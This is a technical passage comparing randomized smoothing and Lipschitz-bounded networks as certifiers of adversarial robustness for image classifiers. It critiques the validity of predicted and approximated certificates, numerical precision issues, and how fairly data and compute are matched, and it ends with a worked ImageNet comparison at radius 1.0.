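Several methods save time by predicting the outcome of sampling. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) train a second network to predict what share of 100,000 noisy copies of an image would get each label. Their program multiplies the predicted shares by 100,000 and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound as if the results were real counts. It returns a radius only if the predicted top class matches the output of PREDICT on about 100 real copies. This takes about 20 milliseconds per image instead of 11 seconds.

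The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for random variation in real counts, but not for mistakes by the second network. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared predicted radii with sampled ones on CIFAR-10, counting only images where both were above 0.25. The predicted radius was too long on 18.7% to 22.9% of the whole test set, depending on σ and the size of the network. On those images, the excess averaged 27% to 37%.

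They point out that the sampled radius is itself a lower bound, so a predicted radius that exceeds it may still be below the exact radius. This explains little of the excess. At σ = 0.25, with a typical sampled radius of 0.54, sampling with 100,000 copies lowers the radius by about 0.008, while the average excess for the largest network was 0.116.

Certified accuracy does not reveal the problem because the second network underestimates radii even more often than it overestimates them. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, the predicted radii give a certified accuracy of 39.5% to 42.3%, compared with 43.1% from real sampling. About a fifth of the individual radii are unproven, even though the overall figure looks conservative. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a stronger mathematical foundation. RRISE also predicts probabilities, but it at least subtracts a margin measured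 on separate images.

### Whether the Laplace-bridged radius is a certificate

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe *Accelerated Smoothing* as lacking formal guarantees and claim such guarantees for their own method. It replaces the noisy runs with three approximations:

1. It treats the network, up to its last layer, as a linear function around the image, so that Gaussian noise on the pixels becomes noise on the scores that is easy to calculate.
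2. It treats the scores as exactly Gaussian, including an allowance for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
3. It replaces the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.

The program then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often each class ranks first and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound. This bound accounts only for the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. With more samples, the bound approaches the Dirichlet probability, which may be far from the network's true p_A.

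Lin and colleagues do prove a bound on the error of the third approximation when the scores vary little. The bound is on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. But it contains an unspecified constant and does not cover the linear approximation in step 1, and the radius formula does not subtract it. Certifying 3σ requires p_A to be at least 0.99865, so an error of 0.00135 in the probability is already too large. Excluding such an error with the usual inequality for converting a divergence into a difference in probability would require a divergence below about 0.000004.

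The linear approximation is valid for small noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about 27.7, half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

Their own comparison shows how much this matters. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, they list these certified accuracies at σ = 0.5:

| ℓ2 radius | Sampling with real noise | Laplace-bridged method |
|---|---|---|
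| 0 | 8.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 81.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 75.2% |

If both columns describe the same network, they cannot both be right. A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.977, and CERTIFY with 100,000 copies would certify almost every image with a p_A above 0.98 at that radius, but it certified none. The method could instead be certifying its own predictor, which computes a label from the approximation, but the smoothing theorem does not apply to that predictor because it is not averaged over Gaussian noise.

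The Laplace-bridged radius is therefore an estimate. Treating it as a certified radius in a comparison with deterministic networks would give smoothing 75 points of certified accuracy that real sampling does not confirm.

Anyone can check a fast method that predicts radii by running the real sampling on about a hundred images. The sample counts give an upper confidence bound on p_A, and that bound gives an upper limit on the radius that the theorem can support. If the predicted radius exceeds this limit on more than a rare image, the method does not certify.

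### Lipschitz constants from below and from above

If the value used for the Lipschitz constant L is too low, every certified radius is too large by the same factor. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is usually computed with the power method. The method starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by W and by the transpose of W and rescales it to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of W times the vector is the estimate.

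Power iteration estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant by how much its weight matrix W stretches a vector of length 1. No such vector can be stretched by more than the largest singular value, so stopping early can underestimate the constant and make the certificate invalid. Gram iteration gives an upper bound instead. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the singular values, and repeats this k times. The Frobenius norm of the resulting matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at least its largest singular value, so the 2ᵏ-th root of that norm is an upper bound on the original constant.

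The table shows the results of both methods on a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9. The power method starts from a vector that has only a small component along the top singular vector, as a random vector in a large layer usually does.

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.901 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.902 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.902 | 1.046 |
| 4 | 0.905 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
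| 20 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

After four steps, the power method's estimate has moved by only 0.004 and appears to have converged, but it is still more than 9% too low. A program that stops when the estimate settles would accept it.

The errors multiply across layers. If each of 20 layers has a constant that is 1% too low, the product is 18% too low and every radius is 22% too large. In the ten-image example, the radius of image 6 would rise from 0.42 to just above 0.5, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 would rise from 50% to 60%. Stopping Gram iteration early would instead lower certified accuracy, which is unfair to the deterministic certifier, but every certificate would still be valid.

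Training can use the power method because only the final certificate needs a proved upper bound. Before certifying, the experimenter should recompute every layer's Lipschitz constant with Gram iteration, or with a full singular value decomposition plus an allowance for rounding error.

A fault in certification code can also void a deterministic result. Tobler and co-authors wrote a certifier for GloRo networks and formally verified it, meaning that a proof checker confirmed that the code meets a mathematical specification. They also reported a model that unverified code had certified on 98.42% of the MNIST handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. If the certificates were valid, attacks within that radius could succeed on at most 1.58% of the images (the match with the radius is a coincidence), but they succeeded on more. At least some of the certificates were therefore false, although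 the theorem of Leino and colleagues was sound.

### Orthogonal layers and low precision

Networks such as *LipNeXt* avoid estimating Lipschitz constants by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so have a constant of exactly 1. To keep the matrices orthogonal during training, *LipNeXt* multiplies each one by the exponential of a small update matrix A. This exponential is orthogonal in exact arithmetic but slow to compute, so the program cuts off its series after the A² term for the smallest updates and after A³ or A⁴ for larger ones.

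Cutting the series off after A² makes the matrix stretch some vectors slightly. The squared singular values of the truncated factor are then 1 + θ⁴/4, where θ measures the size of a rotation in A. With *LipNeXt*'s threshold, one such update can stretch a vector by at most about 0.00002%. The longer series shrink vectors slightly instead, which is safe.

The stretching can add up over thousands of updates, so *LipNeXt* replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. If training stops just after this step, almost none of the error remains. In an ablation without this step, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 72.3% instead of 73.2%. If that run still used a Lipschitz constant of 1 for each matrix, the 72.3% is not strictly certified.

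Number formats could matter more. *LipNeXt* trains in bfloat16, which keeps only two to three significant digits, and reports that an earlier design based on the power method sometimes overflowed in that format. Rounding errors are harder to notice than overflows. On a rough estimate that treats these errors as independent, rounding the weights of an orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 would raise its largest singular value by about 0.2%. A 32-block *LipNeXt* applies three such matrices per block, 96 in total, so the product of their largest singular values could reach about 1.2. In single precision, the same estimate gives an increase of 0.000003% per matrix, which is harmless.

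Programs that train in bfloat16 often keep a more precise copy of the weights, and the paper does not report which format the certification used or any measured singular values for the finished matrices. Since a Lipschitz certificate needs only one run, certifying in single or double precision takes little compute. Voráček and Hein expect rounding errors in the run itself to stay very small in single precision, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant does not magnify them, and a program can track them layer by layer.

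### Rounding in verifiers and deployed networks

Verifiers that pass the problem to a general solver can also issue false certificates because of numerical errors. Voráček and Hein credit this finding to Jia and Rinard (2021) and Zombori et al. (2021). The known fix for bound propagation is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval still contains the exact value.

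A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In a toy 8-bit format that Voráček and Hein use, adding 2.375, 3.75 and 3.25 gives 9 in one order and 9.5 in another. Changing the graphics card or batch size may change the order, so two classes with nearly equal scores may swap places. A verifier can allow for this by requiring the correct class to win by more than the largest possible rounding error, instead of by any positive amount.

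### How the errors compare with α

An α of 0.001 adds at most 0.1 percentage points of false certificates to certified accuracy, on average. A deterministic program needs an accurate Lipschitz constant to keep its error that small. For the larger *LipNeXt* network trained without synthetic images, certified accuracy falls by about 1.1 points for every 0.01 of radius between 72/255 and 108/255. At 108/255, a constant 0.2% too low would add about 0.1 points to certified accuracy.

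| Fault | Size | Compared with 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded Gaussian noise, ordinary networks | Up to 0.4 points on 500 images, in both directions | Too small to separate from sampling error |
| Rounded Gaussian noise, network built to deceive | All of 1,000 images | 1,000 times |
| Radii from *Accelerated Smoothing* | 18.7% to 22.9% of images overstated | About 200 times |
| Laplace-bridged radii at 1.0 | 75.2% against 0.0% | About 750 times |
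| Lipschitz constant 1% too low at 108/255 | About 0.5 points | 5 times |
| Single-precision orthogonal weights | Below 0.001 points | Under a hundredth |

The third row counts images with overstated radii of any length, so it does not translate directly into certified accuracy at one radius. Still, lowering a smoothed classifier's α from 0.001 to 0.000001 would be pointless if its radii came from a prediction. It would also be pointless to prefer a deterministic network for its certainty if its Lipschitz constant were computed with only a few steps of power iteration.

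### Attacking inside the certified radius

An attack tests a finished certifier directly by searching within an image's certified radius for a perturbation that changes the label. A single success proves that a deterministic certifier is faulty. For smoothing, with 10,000 certified images and α = 0.001, at most ten certificates should be false on average, and more than 20 would be false less than 0.2% of the time.

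An attack on a smoothed classifier can falsely appear to succeed, because the attacker also has to estimate the classifier's label by sampling. Jin and colleagues reported floating-point attacks on smoothing in 2022. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them, and suspect that the attack took the majority vote over noisy copies as the label and tried many perturbations in turn. If the correct class has a probability of 0.51 and its rival 0.49, a majority vote over 100 copies is wrong about 38% of the time, so an attacker who tries 20 such perturbations will almost certainly find one that appears to succeed.

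A sound test of a certificate selects the perturbation with one set of noisy copies, then runs PREDICT once on new noisy copies with a small α. An abstention doesn't count as a successful attack. Fooling the base classifier doesn't count either, because the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier.

Passing the attack test is weak evidence that a certificate is valid, because attacks can miss perturbations that exist and certified radii are usually shorter than the distance at which the label changes. If that distance is 1.5 times the valid radius, a fault that lengthens every radius by 22% still leaves the radius too short for any attack within it to succeed. Gradient-based attacks also struggle against the classifiers that Voráček and Hein built, because a test for exact equality gives almost no gradient to follow.

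A two-class linear classifier gives a sharper test because it leaves no such slack. The distance from a point to its decision boundary has a simple formula, and the smoothing radius equals that distance when the probabilities are exact. A Lipschitz program with the correct constant should return the same distance, up to rounding. The experimenter can run CERTIFY 10,000 times on one point with fresh noise and count the radii that exceed the true distance. About ten should do so at α = 0.001, and a count of several hundred would show that the program uses the wrong confidence bound or reuses its first sample. This test checks the statistics and the radius formula but not the rounding behaviour of a different base classifier, so the sound sampler is still needed.

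## Matching training data, network and computing cost

Two certified accuracies with the same norm, radius, test images and validity can still differ because one comes from a larger network, more training images or thousands of times more computation per image. An experimenter can separate these causes only by holding some of them fixed.

In an invented example at one radius, a Lipschitz-bounded network certifies 44% of images through its Lipschitz bound. Smoothing the same network certifies 46%, and smoothing an unconstrained network of the same size, trained on the same images, certifies 58%. A table with only the first and last figures would show a 14-point gap, of which two points come from changing the certificate and twelve from using an unconstrained network.

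Those twelve points count in favour of smoothing for someone choosing a classifier, because only smoothing can use the unconstrained network, but they are irrelevant to which proof is tighter. If the smoothed network had also trained on ten times as many images, the resulting gain would not count in favour of either certifier, since the Lipschitz network could have used the same images.

### The same architecture, trained separately

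Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the deterministic ℓ2 networks of Wong and colleagues on the same pixel scale and with the same architecture. They used the largest network that Wong and colleagues had released, a small residual network (one whose layers add their output to their input), in versions trained for different radii. A smoothed classifier with this architecture certified more images than the deterministic networks at all but the smallest radii, and a smoothed 110-layer classifier certified more at every radius.

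The noise probably causes the exception at the smallest radii. Certified accuracy there is close to clean accuracy. Smoothing lowers clean accuracy, while a network trained for a tiny radius keeps most of it.

The two small networks had the same architecture but different weights. Cohen and colleagues attribute the probabilistic network's lead to the method Wong and colleagues used to train the deterministic one. Wong and colleagues report that this method often drives many filters to exactly zero, so the deterministic network used only part of its nominal size. The gap therefore reflects each certifier together with the training it requires, and the further gain from the 110-layer network reflects size.

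### One network under two certificates

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, kept the weights fixed as well. They took one CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of 5, trained on images with noise of standard deviation 0.4, and certified it in three ways. All three use the formula R = M/(√2·L), with different margins M or constants L:

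- The deterministic certificate uses the margin between the network's own scores and L = 5.
- The smoothing certificate converts the scores of each noisy copy into non-negative numbers that add up to 3, and averages them over 10,000 copies. The noise alone guarantees that this average has a constant of at most 3/(σ√π). Delattre and colleagues chose σ, about 0.34, so that this is also 5.
- The combined certificate uses both the noise and the network's own constant, which together lower L to about 3.95 and lengthen every smoothing radius by about 26%.

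| ℓ2 radius | Lipschitz bound | Smoothing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40.00% | 47.90% | 52.56% |
| 0.19 | 33.57% | 31.99% | 46.17% |
| 0.25 | 27.18% | 28.17% | 39.09% |
| 0.28 | 24.59% | 27.86% | 35.08% |
| 0.42 | 13.65% | 6.42% | 21.90% |
| 0.50 | 9.15% | 0.00% | 13.53% |
| Seconds per image | 0.004 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The smoothing column falls to zero at a radius of 0.50 because the averaged numbers are set to add up to 3. The margin therefore cannot exceed 3, and no radius can exceed 3/(√2·5), about 0.42. A larger total would raise this limit.

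The 31.99% for smoothing at radius 0.19 also looks wrong. If the combined certificate only lengthens the smoothing radii by 26%, the 39.09% of images it certifies at 0.25 are those that smoothing certifies at about 0.20, so smoothing should certify at least 39.09% at 0.19. Smoothing would then certify more images than the Lipschitz bound at every radius up to 0.28.

The shared network was also trained on noisy images, which suits smoothing better than a Lipschitz certificate. The Lipschitz certificate reaches 40% on it at radius 0.14, far below the 61% to 73% that the ten Lipschitz networks in the *LipNeXt* comparison certify at that radius. The table compares certificates on one network, so it is weak evidence about the best system of either kind. It also doesn't show how CERTIFY would have done, because the smoothing column uses a different radius formula. Delattre and colleagues warn against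 reading the higher figures as an "intrinsic superiority" of the random procedure, citing its variability and the computation that sampling requires.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* compared smoothing and a Lipschitz bound on the same network to find out why smoothing did better at high budgets. Smoothing could have had a tighter certificate or benefited from a more accurate unconstrained network. On the shared network, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to overtake the Lipschitz bound. The experimenters chose the best of seven noise levels for each number of copies, which helps smoothing, and counted abstaining pixels as errors.

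The threshold of 1,000 copies may not carry over to classification, because segmentation gives the Lipschitz bound an extra advantage. The bound limits the total change in all the pixels' scores, so the more an attacker changes one pixel's scores, the less they can change the others. If pixel i has a certified radius R_i, an attacker limited to a total ℓ2 perturbation of ε can change the predicted classes of a set of pixels only if the sum of their R_i² is at most ε². For example, if every pixel has a radius of 0.05 and ε is 0.1, no pixel is certified individually, but at most 0.01/0.0025 = 4 of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 × 128 image can change class. The smoothing procedure in the study certifies each pixel separately, so it does not benefit from this joint limit.

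### Smoothing without sampling

Some smoothed classifiers allow their class probabilities to be calculated exactly, which makes certification deterministic. Comparing the exact calculation with sampling on the same classifier shows how much certified accuracy is lost to sampling alone.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) calculates how Gaussian noise affects the output of a simple kind of model. A decision stump returns one of two numbers, depending on whether a single input value is above a threshold. An ensemble averages many stumps and predicts class 1 if the average exceeds 0.5. Under Gaussian noise, the probability that a value crosses a threshold follows directly from Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Stumps that look at different values have independent outputs, so a program can process the input values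 one at a time and keep a table of how likely each running total of stump outputs is.

For example, suppose three stumps each vote for class 1 when their input value is above 0.5, and the three values are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. With σ = 0.5, the noisy values exceed 0.5 with probabilities 0.788, 0.655 and 0.421. The probability that at least two of them exceed 0.5 is 0.689, which gives an exact radius of 0.247. If sampling gave the same proportion at α = 0.001, the radius would be about 0.240 with 100,000 samples and 0.18 with 1,000.

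Horváth and colleagues compared the exact and sampled versions on telling handwritten ones from fives. Exact evaluation gave an average certified radius 33.1% larger than sampling with 100,000 copies, and took about 0.00065 seconds per input.

That 33.1% is probably near the upper end of the loss from sampling. The task is easy, so many images have a p_A very close to 1. Sampling caps their radii at 3.81σ, and they count heavily toward the average radius. For the earlier image with p_A = 0.99, sampling 100,000 copies reduces the radius by less than 2%. A comparison at moderate radii with a large n therefore puts smoothing at only a slight statistical disadvantage.

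Levine and Feizi (2021) removed sampling for deep networks in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*. Their certificates are in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The method draws a splitting point s between 0 and 2λ instead of adding noise. The parameter λ is at least 0.5 and controls how much detail is lost. The point s splits the pixel range from 0 to 1, and each value becomes the midpoint of the part it lies in. With s = 0.4, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a value of 0.9 becomes 0.7. If s is 1 or more, every value becomes 0.5.

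If an attacker changes a pixel by δ, its processed value changes only if s falls between the old and new values, which has probability |δ|/(2λ). By the union bound, the probability that at least one pixel's processed value changes is at most the ℓ1 length of the perturbation divided by 2λ. No class probability can change by more than that, so the certified radius is λ(p_A − p_B). With λ = 2, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 1.4.

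The union bound holds even if the splitting points of different pixels depend on one another, so one random draw can set them all. Because pixel values have 256 levels, there are only 2λ × 255 distinct draws, which is 255 for λ = 0.5 and 1,020 for λ = 2. The certifier runs the network once per draw and gets exact probabilities, whereas earlier ℓ1 smoothing used 100,000 random copies of each image.

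Levine and Feizi report much larger certificates than sampled ℓ1 smoothing had given. They attribute the gain to the absence of statistical error and to a base classifier that performs better on split images than on noisy ones. Because the gain combines both effects, measuring the effect of sampling alone would require drawing splitting points at random for the same trained network and comparing the result with the exact average.

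Gaussian smoothing of a deep network has no comparable shortcut. Levine and Feizi describe a deterministic ℓ2 method by Kao et al. (2020) whose running time grows exponentially with the dimension of the smoothed space, so it smooths only a low-dimensional space after several Lipschitz-bounded layers. For ordinary ℓ2 smoothing, the practical check is to repeat the certification with more noisy copies of each input.

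### Extra data and pretrained networks

Smoothing works with any base classifier, so it can use networks that others have already trained. Carlini et al. (2023) put a denoising diffusion model in front of a pretrained classifier. Each noisy copy of the input passes through both, and the smoothing theorem applies to the pair as a single base classifier.

Delattre and colleagues applied this method to CIFAR-10 with the same n and α as Cohen and colleagues. They also certified the same pretrained networks with a new procedure that averages softened scores instead of counting votes, and bounds the average more tightly when the scores vary little between copies. Every column in the table uses the best noise level at each radius.

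| ℓ2 radius | 2019 networks, vote counts | Denoiser and pretrained classifier, vote counts | Same networks, new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 74.41% | 76.21% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58.25% | 60.22% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 40.96% | 43.76% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 29.91% | 32.35% |

Changing the networks and their training data raised certified accuracy by 8 to 15 points, while changing the certification procedure added 2 to 3. A small part of the first gain may come from the radius formula, because Delattre and colleagues bound the runner-up class separately and CERTIFY does not. On ImageNet, the pretrained networks reach 69.57% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with a tenth as many noisy copies as were used in 2019, when certified accuracy was 49%.

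Extra images also help Lipschitz networks. Brau and colleagues report that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of images generated by diffusion models, by up to 8 points in some cases. They also cite Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% of certified accuracy. If that 5% means percentage points, then at that rate a gain of 8 points would take about three times as many images, and a gain of 15 points would take eight times as many.

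Gains of this kind soon require far more computation. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate for networks trained against attacks, without certificates: raising robust accuracy from 74% to its plateau of about 90% would increase training computation from about 10²¹ operations to about 10³⁰.

Comparing a smoothed pretrained classifier with a Lipschitz network trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images favours smoothing, because the pretrained classifier has learned from more data. Conversely, comparing the 2019 smoothed models with a Lipschitz network trained on generated images favours the deterministic side by a similar amount.

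Both sides can use diffusion models, but a Lipschitz network trains on the generated images, while denoised smoothing runs the diffusion model on every noisy copy. An experimenter can give both sides the same diffusion model and labelled images. Neither side then uses outside photographs if the diffusion model was trained only on the benchmark's training set, and both benefit from them if it was trained on a larger collection. The classifier's pretraining is harder to match, because Lipschitz networks need their own architecture and training, so they cannot simply use a standard pretrained network.

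### Counting the computation

A Lipschitz-bounded network gives a label and a certified radius in one run. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, randomized smoothing took 0.15 seconds to label an ImageNet image and 110 seconds to certify one. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds.

A service that labels a million ImageNet-sized images a day would need about two graphics cards to run PREDICT with 100 copies of each image. Certifying each image as well would take about 1,270 cards. Most smoothed systems would therefore return only labels and rely on a certified accuracy measured beforehand on test images. That average does not tell a user whether a particular image has a large radius. Computing a radius from the same 100 copies would not help much, because the largest radius they can certify at σ = 0.25 is 0.38, below the radius of 0.5 at which that model certifies 49% of test images.

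The Lipschitz network provides a radius for each new image with no extra computation. Comparing only certified accuracy leaves out this advantage, while comparing only the computation for certificates leaves out that a smoothed system may need only labels. A table should give the computation needed both to predict a label and to certify a radius.

Running times depend on the software as well as the method. In the Delattre table, 10,000 noisy copies took only 225 times as long as one run, presumably because a graphics card processes large batches efficiently. In the segmentation study's street-scene comparison, 60 to 120 copies took about 600 times as long as the Lipschitz certificate. At radius 0.17, going from 60 to 120 copies increased the time from 60.3 to 63.3 seconds, which suggests about 0.05 seconds per run. The 120 runs would then take about 6 seconds, and computing a statistical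 test for each of a million pixels would take most of the rest. Faster code for those tests would reduce the factor of 600 without changing the networks.

Those extra 60 runs also reversed the ranking. Smoothing certified 38.91% of pixels with 60 copies and 84.84% with 120, compared with 77.34% for the Lipschitz network. The reversal is probably due to the correction for testing a million pixels at once. With α = 0.001, the usual form of such a correction allows the first pixel an error probability of only about 10⁻⁹. To certify radius 0.17, a pixel then needs at least 95 copies that all agree at σ = 0.2, or 62 at σ = 0.3, so 60 copies are too few at either noise level. The 60-copy run had to use σ = 0.4, where the images are much noisier. Either method could look clearly better if only one budget were reported, so a fair comparison would plot certified accuracy against runs per image.

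Reported running times can also leave out part of the computation. Delattre and colleagues report 6.46 seconds for 10,000 copies on ImageNet with the denoiser and pretrained classifier, or 0.65 milliseconds per copy. Cohen and colleagues needed 1.1 milliseconds per copy for a ResNet-50 alone, on a graphics card of the same generation. Either Delattre and colleagues' time leaves out the denoiser or they used several cards.

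The computation needed for one run varies between networks. Brau and colleagues explain that some Lipschitz layers compute a truncated series for each input, while others each apply a Fourier transform and its inverse. A large Lipschitz network may also need many times the operations of a small base classifier. If it needs 100 times as many, producing one label takes as much computation as running PREDICT with 100 noisy copies of the input, so operations per answer are a better unit of comparison than runs.

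Training compute also differs between certifiers, although training happens only once. Many Lipschitz networks compute their constrained weights at every training step and pass gradients through that calculation. Training a smoothed base classifier on noisy images takes about as much compute as training an ordinary network. A pretrained base classifier requires no training by the experimenter, but its original training still used compute.

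Certification can still take more computation than training. Training on one image takes roughly three runs of the network, because computing the gradients takes about twice as long as the run itself. One pass over the CIFAR-10 training set therefore takes about 150,000 runs. Certifying the 10,000 test images with CERTIFY takes a billion runs, as much computation as about 6,700 passes over the training set. With the same total computation, an experimenter could instead train a larger Lipschitz network or use more generated images, and a comparison that matches only training time would not account for this.

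### What to report

| Item | Lipschitz-bounded network | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Number from the benchmark, number generated, and what the generator learned from | The same, plus the pretraining data of the classifier and of any denoiser |
| Network | Parameters and operations per run | The same, with the denoiser included |
| Training computation | Total operations, including those that maintain the Lipschitz constraint | Total operations, with pretraining listed separately |
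| Cost of a label | One run, in operations | n for PREDICT times the operations per run |
| Cost of a label and radius | The same single run | n₀ + n for CERTIFY times the operations per run |
| Time | Seconds per image, hardware and batch size | The same, with statistical tests separate from network runs |

Two further experiments would show where a gap in certified accuracy comes from. The first smooths the Lipschitz network, which requires no new training and separates the effect of the certificate from that of the network, although a network trained without noise may perform badly when smoothed. The second retrains the smoothed base classifier from scratch on the same images as the Lipschitz network, with a similar number of operations per run, which removes the advantage of outside data. If only one can be run, the second is the better choice, because in the CIFAR-10 figures above the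 networks and their data made several times as much difference as the certification procedure.

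## A comparison worked from published results

Papers on probabilistic and deterministic certifiers both report certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. For CIFAR-10, the tables for Lipschitz-based certifiers stop at a radius of 108/255, so the comparison at 1.0 must rely on bounds.

### ImageNet at radius 1.0

*LipNeXt* reports the highest deterministic figure, with a two-billion-parameter network that certifies 22.4% of images. LiResNet, the only earlier network in the same column, certifies 14.2%. BRONet, the strongest other Lipschitz design of 2025, has no entry at this radius.

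For smoothing, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report 51.2% certified accuracy in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They pretrain a network called rRCM so that versions of one image with slightly different amounts of noise get similar internal representations, then fine-tune it to label noisy images. Unlike denoised smoothing, rRCM needs only one network. The table lists results from their ImageNet comparison, with the first three rows included for historical context.

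| Smoothing method | Year | n | Certified at 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Gaussian noise | 2019 | 100,000 | 37.0% | 80 |
| Ensemble of base classifiers | 2021 | 100,000 | 44.6% | 240 |
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier | 2022 | 10,000 | 41.4% | 232 |
| rRCM-B | 2025 | 10,000 | 45.2% | 6 |
| rRCM-B | 2025 | 100,000 | 45.6% | 53 |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 2025 | 100,000 | 51.2% | 101 |

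The 2022 method used a tenth as many copies as the two older ones. Judging by the two rRCM-B rows, this probably lowered its accuracy only slightly at radius 1.0. In those rows, using ten times as many copies adds 0.4 points at radius 1.0 and 1.0 point at radii 1.5 and 2.0.

The next table gives the details needed to compare the leading entry of each family. It also includes the 2019 model of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.50, because its settings are better documented.

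| Item | *LipNeXt* | rRCM-B-Deep | 2019 smoothing (history) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified at ℓ2 radius 1.0 | 22.4% | 51.2% | 37% |
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1, implied by the radius 36/255 | Not in the results section | 0 to 1 |
| Input size | Not stated | Not in the results section | 224 × 224 |
| Clean accuracy of the same model | 41.0% | Not in the results table; between 51.2% and 77.4% | 57% |
| σ | None | 0.5 or 1.0, since 0.25 cannot reach this radius | 0.50 |
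| n and α | None | 100,000 and 0.001 | 100,000 and 0.001 |
| Test images | Number not stated | 500 | 500 |
| Abstentions | Every image gets a radius | Rule not in the results section | Count as not certified |
| Extra data | None | None mentioned | None |
| Network | 2 billion parameters | Vision transformer; size not in the results section | ResNet-50 |
| Cost of a label and radius | One run; seconds not stated | 100,000 runs, 101 seconds | 100,100 runs, 110 seconds |
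| Validity concern | Number format used for certification not stated | Rounded noise; unclear whether σ is fixed per model | Rounded noise |

As published, smoothing leads by 28.8 points.

Lei and colleagues certify with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and report one row per method, with the best result over σ at each radius, so the 77.4% clean accuracy and the 51.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 may come from different models. But any model that certifies 51.2% of images at radius 1.0 also classifies at least 51.2% correctly at radius 0, which is more than the Lipschitz network's 41.0%. The smoothed model is therefore ahead on both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 1.0, even if its σ and exact clean accuracy are unknown.

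Their wording, that they "certify each sample at three different noise levels", leaves unclear whether they chose σ separately for each image, which would be invalid without a further proof. Even if they did, only two of the three noise levels can reach radius 1.0, so one of them must certify at least half of the 51.2%, or 25.6%. This is still above 22.4%, though by less than the sampling error. The 2019 model doesn't have this ambiguity because it uses one stated σ. Its 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy both exceed the Lipschitz network's figures, so the ranking holds.

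*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives a valid way to vary σ within one system by smoothing two networks in turn. The first picks a noise level for the image from a short list, and CERTIFY gives a radius within which this choice stays the same. The second labels the image under the chosen noise and gets its own radius. Every image within the smaller of the two radii uses the same σ, so the ordinary theorem applies.

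Each stage gets half of α, which lowers the largest certifiable radius at n = 100,000 only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. Inference takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. A curve for this system comes from a single classifier, so it needs no best-over-sigma correction.

Sun and colleagues report a 17.1% relative gain on ImageNet at radius 1.0 over earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image. If the best earlier method certified 40%, the new one would certify 46.8%, not 57.1%. Because the 17.1% is a relative gain, it can't go into a table beside the 51.2%.

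A figure of 51.2% means 256 of 500 images, with a 95% interval of ±4.4 points. *LipNeXt* does not say how many images it certified. If it used all 50,000, its error is ±0.4 points. Correcting for possible false certificates lowers smoothing's figure by about one more point. The gap is then about 28 ± 4 points, so the ranking does not change. The gap to the 2019 model is 14.6 points before the same correction, also well beyond the error.

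More computation would reduce the error. Certifying all 50,000 validation images on one graphics card would take about 58 days with rRCM-B-Deep, or three and a half days with rRCM-B and 10,000 copies per image. The 45.2% for rRCM-B would be twice the Lipschitz figure.

Neither recent paper gives the input size for its ImageNet results, and an ℓ2 radius grows with the side length of the image. If *LipNeXt* shrank its images by averaging while rRCM used full-size ones, LipNeXt's radius of 1.0 would correspond to a larger radius on the full-size image. Lei and colleagues still certify 25.0% with rRCM at a radius of 2.5, so rRCM ranks higher unless LipNeXt's images had less than 40% of the full side length, or fewer than about 90 pixels against 224.

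The pixel scale could also matter, because diffusion models often take pixel values from −1 to 1. If Lei and colleagues added noise on that scale, their radius of 2.0 would be 1.0 on the usual scale. At 2.0 they certify 32.6%, still about ten points ahead, so the ranking stays the same after all three adjustments. Nothing in the paper suggests this mistake, and its table lists the results beside older ones on the 0-to-1 scale.

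*LipNeXt* also reports 30.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 for its one-billion-parameter network, but that figure comes from a scaling experiment on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. A network of the same shape reaches 21.1% on all 1,000 classes, so using the 30.0% figure would favour the deterministic side by about nine points.

### CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0

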